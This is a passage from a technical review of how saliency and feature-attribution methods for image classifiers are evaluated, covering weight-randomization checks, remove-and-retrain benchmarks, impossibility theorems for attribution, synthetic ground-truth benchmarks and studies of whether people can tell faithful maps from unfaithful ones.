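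Entropy is also a poor proxy for noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared a direct measure of noise with five measures of how concentrated or compressible a map is, including histogram entropy, for six attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. None of the five ranked the methods in the same order as the noise measure. One method's maps had a few isolated spikes, which some measures scored as concentration even though the area around the spikes was still noisy. All the maps came from trained networks, so the result doesn't directly test the comparison before and after randomization, but it suggests that one should look at the maps before reading a change in entropy as a change in noise or information.

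The efficient version therefore avoids one bias by ignoring which pixels have the high scores, the most important information in a saliency map. It can supplement a direct comparison of maps but can't replace one.

### A yes-or-no check

None of these critics disputes the principle behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method for debugging or explanation if its maps are independent of the model. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the predictions and hence the map, but they object to ranking methods by how much the map changes. In their view, a similarity score can be evidence of whether randomization had an effect, but it can't show that one attribution method is better than another.

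A yes-or-no check still needs a rule for what counts as an effect, and accepting any measurable change is very lenient. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of all the methods they tested changed to some degree, so all of them would pass. Yona and Greenfeld had also concluded that a carefully run check may be too weak to distinguish between the methods now in use.

Under a better rule, based on the control that Lucatelli and colleagues used, a saliency method passes only if the trained model's map is less similar to random models' maps than those maps are to one another. Structure from the input raises both similarities and noise lowers both, so neither can easily produce a pass on its own. With very noisy maps, both similarities would be near zero, and the check would be inconclusive rather than wrongly counted as a pass. The rule does not solve the problem of the single centred object.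 For that, the experimenter needs a task where the correct maps for trained and random networks differ.

Developers can also test whether a map depends on particular layers, not just whether it depends on the model at all. The evidence indicates that guided backpropagation maps depend on the lower layers but practically not on the top ones, which tells a developer more than a single verdict would. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) called early on for checks that disrupt the network less than randomizing a layer or training on corrupted labels.

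Researchers have only partly changed how they use these tests. Zimmermann and Loho cite the critique and describe the weight test as a complementary diagnostic, yet they also say that one setting of SplitLRP performs "best" because its maps had the lowest similarity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) makes a claim closer to what the test can support. It presents a method for explaining how near a model places two items, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. The researchers randomized the layers cumulatively from the top down and from the bottom up, and also one at a time. In both cumulative tests, the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized, which the researchers took to confirm that the method depends on what the model has learned.

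## Does a method that responds to the weights show what the model relies on?

A map that ignores the weights cannot describe the network, so a faithful method has to respond to them. But responding is not enough. Suppose someone computes the gradient map of a photograph and then moves each pixel's score to a different position, using one fixed shuffle for every image and every network. Rank correlation compares two maps position by position, so shuffling both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. With four pixels, and a shuffle that simply reverses the order:

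| | Trained network | Random network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 3, 2) | −0.2 |
| Shuffled map | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | −0.2 |

On this measure, the shuffled map does exactly as well as the gradient in the weight test, and it also does as well under the stricter rule that compares random networks with one another. But for a real photograph, the shuffled map would be a field of dots that wouldn't show which parts of the image matter.

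### Deleting the pixels and retraining

In an occlusion test, a network may fail simply because the altered images look unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

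Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the retraining part of the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. The share removed is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.

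Removing the features that a good ranking puts first takes away information the classifier needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with four informative features and 12 useless ones, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features on top. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

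For the real experiments they added two controls that know nothing about the network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is an edge detector. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
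| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Although the plain gradient passed the weight test and guided backpropagation failed it, both did worse here than a random ranking and an edge detector. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Averaging noisy maps with ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02 per cent, almost as high as with none removed.

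SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Suppose one pixel's gradient is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in the next, while another's is 1 in both. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0. Both successful methods thus favour pixels where the gradient is large in either direction.

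The basic methods did no better than guessing partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, so a strongly negative pixel counted as one of the least important. When they squared the maps first, which produces the same ranking as taking absolute values, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone doesn't explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, though. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

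This suggests a weakness in ROAR. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered missing pixels, but not for a bird that is missing altogether. A method might then do well just by producing smooth blobs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) has some evidence for this from ROAR on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, was among the best methods, while for Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation accuracy didn't drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping Grad-CAM, so they smoothed their own method's maps, and its result rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark called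 ROAD.

Several methods did worse than the random ranking, which is also odd, because even an uninformative ranking should tie with it. This is possibly because the grey pixels form a pattern of their own. If a map traces a bird's outline and those pixels turn grey, the outline is still visible, and the new network can learn to use it.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a map of one network by training another. If two parts of an image carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them, a faithful map highlights that part. When that part is removed, the retrained network uses the other, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and measure several levels of removal partly to detect it. A poor ROAR result therefore does not prove that a map is unfaithful, but it does mean that the gradient's good record on the weight test is little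 evidence that it picks out the pixels that carry the information.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer would most like a saliency map to reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether saliency maps can do this by planting faults. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. A network trained on such data can learn, for example, to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag.

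They then checked that the network had learned to associate the cue with a class by adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes and counting how often its prediction switched to the class with the cue. They called the network spurious if the figure was above 85 per cent, and normal if it was below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

For a spurious network and a tagged image, the correct map highlights the tag and nothing else. The researchers could therefore make these comparisons, using SSIM for each:

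- **Known cue:** the spurious network's map of a tagged image against a map of the tag alone. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the spurious network's map of an untagged image against the normal network's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because the fault leaves no visible trace.
- **False alarm:** the normal network's map of a tagged image against a map of the tag alone. A high value is bad, because the map blames a tag that the network does not use.

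Some of the results for the tag:

| Comparison | Bone age, gradient | Bone age, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in the weight test, was best at showing a tag the researchers already knew about, but false alarms make that result much less useful. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was slightly more similar to the tag-only map (0.76) than the spurious network's was (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network. Shared blank areas probably inflate both similarity scores, since a map of the tag alone is almost entirely blank.

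In the case of the unknown cue, even a perfectly faithful map will not reveal the fault if the image contains no tag to highlight. The measurements are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and apart from guided backpropagation the methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the spurious and normal networks produced rather different maps. The tag may not be the cause, because two normal networks with different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the paper gives no figure for that comparison. In practice, a developer has one suspect network and no sound copy to compare it with.

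Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even when the researchers knew about them, with known-cue similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35. That result needs some caution because an appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on bone-age networks with the blur, without explaining the difference.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the results of TCAV (a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images), the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

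| Shown to participants | Not told, normal | Not told, spurious | Told, normal | Told, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users who knew about possible cues rated the spurious network below the midpoint, and the paper concludes that the other methods were ineffective. This is slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad, whose users rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, the same gap as for TCAV. Still, their median rating of 3 for the spurious network is not a clear warning, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more of a conclusion.

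*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and argues that some types of explanation may help detect cues that the user does not know about. It proposes a measure for every type of explanation. But people can deliberately build a model so that its explanations look harmless, which makes a reassuring map weaker evidence when the developer has something to hide.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

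Integrated Gradients and SHAP have mathematical guarantees that other methods lack, most notably completeness, but these guarantees do not ensure that the scores are useful. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness, and Wang and colleagues warn that such axioms may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

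Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this worry in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem concerns questions about what the model does near the input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether the output changes at all if the watermark on an X-ray changes.

Consider a model with one feature, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the score, which has to be the output at 2 minus the output at 0:

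| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | If the input rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| max(x/2, 1 − x/2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

The first three models get the same score, although they respond to a small increase in three different ways. The first and last models respond identically near 2, but one scores 1 and the other 0. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a small increase will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

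The theorem extends this to models with many features, under these conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. An all-black image almost always does.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and to bend freely elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks are.

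Linearity extends the example to many features. If a model depends on only one feature, the others drop out and the one-feature calculation applies. The theorem then limits any rule for guessing the model's behaviour from the score. If a rule is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every model whose output rises, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 20 per cent of the time for models whose output falls. Ignoring the score and guessing "rises" at random 80 per cent of the time would do as well.

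The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

It is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived cases. One is an average over simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. (This holds if the baseline averages zero, a condition missing from the printed statement. With a single baseline at 0.8 and n = 2, the disagreement is only about 2 per cent.)

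The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. Each experiment changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded the change in output, and checked whether the attribution scores would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result matters less for saliency maps than it might seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people read a map by regions.

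The theorem does not apply to several questions. In a linear model, all of these methods identify each feature's effect correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, but they do not show that it can answer questions about larger changes. The theorem also does not cover questions about the baseline itself. In the example, the score of 1 equals the amount the output would drop if the input went from 2 back to 0.

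### Narrower questions and closer baselines

Defenders of attribution can reply that scores were never meant for answering every question about a model. Sarpong and Commey make this argument and give researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting the baseline and the other choices behind a map. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the idea more precise by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. This definition rules out the problem that ROAR tried to solve by retraining, but a method that is faithful for one set of changes may not be faithful for another.

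Another possible reply is to choose a better baseline. If we move the baseline in the example from 0 to 1.9, the four models score 0.05, 0, −0.1 and 0.05, and every sign agrees with what happens just above 2. The theorem does not apply to questions about changes of 0.1 or more, because the baseline is inside the neighbourhood. But the score accounts for a change of at most 0.1 in the output, and Integrated Gradients is little more than a gradient multiplied by a small step. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues with baselines further away, setting every feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but both often performed close to chance. The researchers knew of no way to tell in advance which baseline would suit a task.

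They recommend stating the question and then testing the model directly. For example, one can learn whether a network responds to a watermark by changing the watermark and checking whether the output changes. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly, but the number of evaluations needed grows quickly with the number of features. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent change in the output after five random changes to the feature of up to 5 per cent each. For ten pixels that vary together, they estimate that a chance of over 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 evaluations.

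*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) took this direct approach inside a model. It changed the strength of 116 features, which a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network) had extracted from the model's internal activity, and compared the effects with the attribution scores. In the linear version of the experiment, scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. With a multilayer perceptron, the correlation with size was 0.28, and no method predicted the direction reliably. The paper calls the correlations with size moderate, which seems to overstate them. One would expect the failure on direction, given the three models that share a score of 1.

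*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. In its simulations with two features of equal effect, both versions of SHAP reversed the order about half the time. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so the exact ranking of pixels within a region may mean very little.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

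Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 try to supply the missing ground truth, but they differ in where they get it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background gives no clue to the class, so highlighting it is an error. Some of the shapes are very small, so the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and related methods have difficulty isolating them. But a network may recognize a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

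Several models can fit the same data equally well while using different features, so knowing how the data arose does not tell us which features a trained model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) addresses this problem by combining synthetic data with handcrafted models, whose workings the researchers know because they set them. However, a handcrafted model may have little in common with a trained one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes another approach in its survey of image benchmarks, which is to alter parts of an image and use the resulting changes in the model's predictions to determine which parts the model relies on.

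Planted cues can make methods look better than they are. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task. An artificial lesion pasted into a medical scan usually stands out, so a method that responds only to contrast would find it and score well. Guided backpropagation may have done so well on the "MGH" tag for the same reason.

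These benchmarks do not yet produce a ranking of methods. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (2026) notes that researchers write their own code to generate test data for each study, and it offers a shared package instead. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between faithfulness, measured by intervening on the image, and stability under small disturbances. Looking at the maps could not have revealed this trade-off. The paper's own method combines gradients with the measured effects of changing whole regions. It was consistently more faithful than gradients alone in deletion tests, but it needs extra computation.

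*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on whether maps that depend more on the weights are more accurate. Cedro and Chlebus tested five attribution methods on 11 networks, using two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, and measured how well each map agreed with a human-outlined region. Networks pretrained on other images produced maps that depended more on the learned weights, but those maps did not consistently agree better with the outlines. Maps from larger networks usually agreed no better than those from smaller ones. Some networks predicted well even though their maps fell almost entirely outside the outlined region. Those maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the network was relying on something else.

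## Can people tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one?

When a saliency map highlights something unexpected, the viewer has to decide whether to doubt the map or the network. Researchers can test how well people do this by showing them maps or models with known faults. The results so far are mostly discouraging, although maps have helped people with some tasks.

### Maps that miss the face

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, showed people maps that were plainly wrong. They asked 1,058 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. They assigned the workers at random to groups of about 83. One group saw only the photographs, and another also saw a neural network's guess. Three more groups saw the network's guess along with one of these maps:

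- **Strong:** an Integrated Gradients map of the network that made the guess. It mostly highlighted the areas around the eyes and lines on the face.
- **Spurious:** an Integrated Gradients map of a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- **Random:** a cluster of blobs near the border of the picture, which a program placed there without using the network or the photograph.

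Afterwards the workers rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

| Workers saw | Mean error in years | Rating of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's guess helped, but adding a map made no statistically significant difference, whatever the map's quality. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year. Workers rated even the random maps above the midpoint of 4 on average. Some workers noticed the problem, and one called the maps "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others noticed it but followed the network anyway because its guesses seemed about right.

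The guesses came from the same good network in every group, so following them was sensible and ignoring a bad map did workers no harm. Their errors therefore don't show whether they recognized the bad maps. The ratings are more direct evidence, but workers answered a single question about whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, and a blob beside someone's ear may be easy to understand without being reasonable.

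### Models with planted defects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put the fault in the model rather than in the saliency map. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom reported experience with machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready to sell.

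The researchers used gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, which had done comparatively well in the randomization tests. They showed people maps from a working classifier, one with a random output layer and one trained on random labels. They trained a fourth classifier on images of dogs with swapped backgrounds, so that beagles always stood in a canyon and pugs on a highway. In a fifth condition, they gave the working classifier breeds it had never seen.

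Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with random weights or random labels. But they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they usually gave this as their reason. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether they would have noticed the defect from the maps alone.

The swapped backgrounds are a better test, because participants saw the dogs in front of the backgrounds from training, where such a classifier should usually name the right breed. The mean ratings were:

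| Map | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty classifier at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients maps. For all three methods, most participants said the faulty classifier's map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

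Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That conclusion seems too harsh for the gradient and SmoothGrad, even though some participants still recommended the faulty classifier. But participants may have reacted to the strange backgrounds rather than to the maps. The study had no group that saw photographs and predictions without maps, so we can't tell how much the maps contributed. The researchers also point out that people already know what many dog breeds look like and might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task.

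Some defects barely change how a saliency map looks. In the same paper, the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in a bird-or-dog task, then compared maps of the same training image from a network that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every attribution method. In another test, they gave small pictures of clothing to a network trained on ImageNet and to one trained on clothing. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 but a rank correlation of about zero. A viewer would see similar shapes in both maps, although their pixel rankings were unrelated.

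### Data scientists and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested 197 data scientists, using tables of data instead of images. The model used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and charts showed how much each feature, such as age or education, contributed. Half of the participants saw charts from SHAP, and the other half saw charts of a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate function for each feature, so its charts show the model itself.

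The researchers also randomly assigned participants to real or manipulated charts. To make the manipulated charts, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This made the explanations false without changing the models.

Participants were equally confident that the explanations were reasonable whether the charts were real or manipulated. But those who saw manipulated charts had less confidence in the model, even though it was unchanged. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong and blamed the model instead of the chart. But they rated the model no less ready for deployment, and about two thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly. One participant who saw manipulated charts used the features to tell a story about a typical high earner and concluded that it made sense.

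Depending on the type of chart, only 1.9 to 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately say what the score axis showed. The researchers had also watched 11 data scientists work through six common problems with data and models, of which the data scientists identified 2.5 on average. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Another saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. Yet the group rated their own understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

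Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer rated the model less ready for deployment and were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and confidence strong, but the correlation was only −0.17.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when the explanation they see is accurate. Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants could inspect a model's workings directly. Too much of this information overloaded them and could lead them to follow the model when it was wrong. The models were linear, so participants saw the actual weights but had trouble using them.

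Later experiments on data scientists have not been much more encouraging. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues found that people with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. They attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed and interviewed 23 novice and expert data scientists. The novices used the tools out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. Caution may help experts catch false explanations, but this study doesn't show how often they catch them.

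### Catching a wrong prediction

A map could be useful without anyone judging its faithfulness, if it helped people notice wrong predictions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this on 320 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs, each with the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was right. Some judged photographs from a range of ImageNet classes, and others judged only dog breeds.

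One group had no further help. The others, each with at least 30 people, also saw one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which comes from searching for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score
- a salient-object map, from a separate network trained to mark the most eye-catching object, with no input from the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly to the photograph

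The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The salient-object map is a good control because it contains no information about the classifier. People who used it did about as well as those who used Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the heat maps often highlighted the main object whether the prediction was right or wrong, which would explain why they gave people so little help in judging it. How well a map located the object was also only weakly correlated with whether it helped (at most 0.22).

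The accuracies depend heavily on the mix of photographs. A third had the correct label, another third were ordinary photographs that the network had mislabelled, and the rest were images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group did on the dogs. Participants didn't know this, so the low scores don't mean that they were careless. But overall accuracy partly reflects how willing each group was to reject labels, and people with salient-object maps rejected more than the others did.

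Heat maps gave better results when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and reweighted the rest to match their frequency in the full ImageNet data. People then scored 84.8 per cent with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8 per cent with a heat map. A computer that accepted every label above a confidence threshold scored 80.8 per cent. But people given the salient-object heat map also outscored the computer, so much of the benefit may come from pointing people to the object rather than informing them about the classifier. On dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the computer, while those with the three training images did slightly better.

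The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The five shown Grad-CAM maps judged 68.0 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six shown training images. This is weak evidence, because the gap just misses statistical significance even if we count every answer as independent. The researchers also left out the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because in a pilot they had found these methods' maps too noisy to be useful.

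*HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, 2021) reports a similar result from nearly 1,000 participants. It covered Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret (BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). The explanations were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In what appears to be one of its tasks, as described by Colin, Fel and colleagues in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants saw four predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

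*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, since such ratings are known to be unreliable. It also objects that, for networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, *HIVE* hid the scores for how strongly each example matched, although the network uses them to decide. These objections to the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results are fair, but they hardly affect the Grad-CAM results.

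### Why an expected map is convincing

People can't see a network's calculations, so they compare the map with what they would look at themselves. Someone looking at a photograph of a beagle picks out parts such as the head and legs, and judges how well the map's bright areas match them. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats this perceived match as one important part of how people use saliency maps. For the sound dog classifier, 30 per cent of participants who saw gradient maps and 40 per cent of those who saw SmoothGrad maps said the map highlighted the part they expected.

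That comparison tests only plausibility, so a viewer who relies on it will be right in two cases and wrong in two:

| | Plausible map | Implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Viewer rightly accepts it. Example: the strokes of a digit, for a network that reads digits. | Viewer wrongly rejects it. Example: the snow behind a wolf, for a network that relies on snow. |
| **Unfaithful** | Viewer wrongly accepts it. Example: a bird's outline that stays the same when the output layer is random. | Viewer rightly rejects it. Example: random blobs beside a face. |

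People who judge a map by eye cannot catch one that is unfaithful but plausible, because nothing in it looks wrong. They also tend to reject faithful maps that look implausible, even when those maps expose a fault in the network. A more careful viewer might accept the strange map and reject the network. That would be right for the snow but wrong for the blobs, and viewers often can't tell from a single map which case they are seeing. The data scientists who saw scrambled charts made the mistake of losing confidence in the model, which had not changed.

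A plausible map can even be evidence against a method. Suppose a network relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A faithful method will highlight the object 80 times, while a method that just traces the object's edges will highlight it all 100 times. Imagine a viewer who thinks at first that the two methods are equally likely to have made the map. After seeing one map that highlights the object, the probability that it came from the faithful method is

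0.8 / (0.8 + 1.0) = 0.44

so it has fallen slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent. A map that highlighted the background would be much more informative, because the edge tracer could not have produced it. A viewer who accepts the first map and rejects the second has drawn the wrong conclusion both times.

### When maps helped people predict a model

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from Colin and colleagues, who tested whether people could learn from maps to predict what a network would do, rather than asking them whether a map looked right. They recruited 1,150 participants on Mechanical Turk and, after excluding careless ones, had about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images.

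Different groups of about 30 people saw maps from different attribution methods during the study phase. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps computed from the photograph without the network. Nobody saw a map for the new images, because it could have revealed the network's prediction.

The three tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals was little help.
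- **Leaves:** the network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't distinguish by the leaf's shape. The useful clues were details such as the veins and the edge.
- **Foxes:** the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions were wrong.

The accuracies below, in per cent, are averages over the three rounds:

| Map during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
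|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| From the photograph alone | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. SmoothGrad also helped significantly, as did occlusion maps, which show how much the score drops when each region is covered. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains of about 8 to 10 points for leaves. No method helped significantly for foxes.

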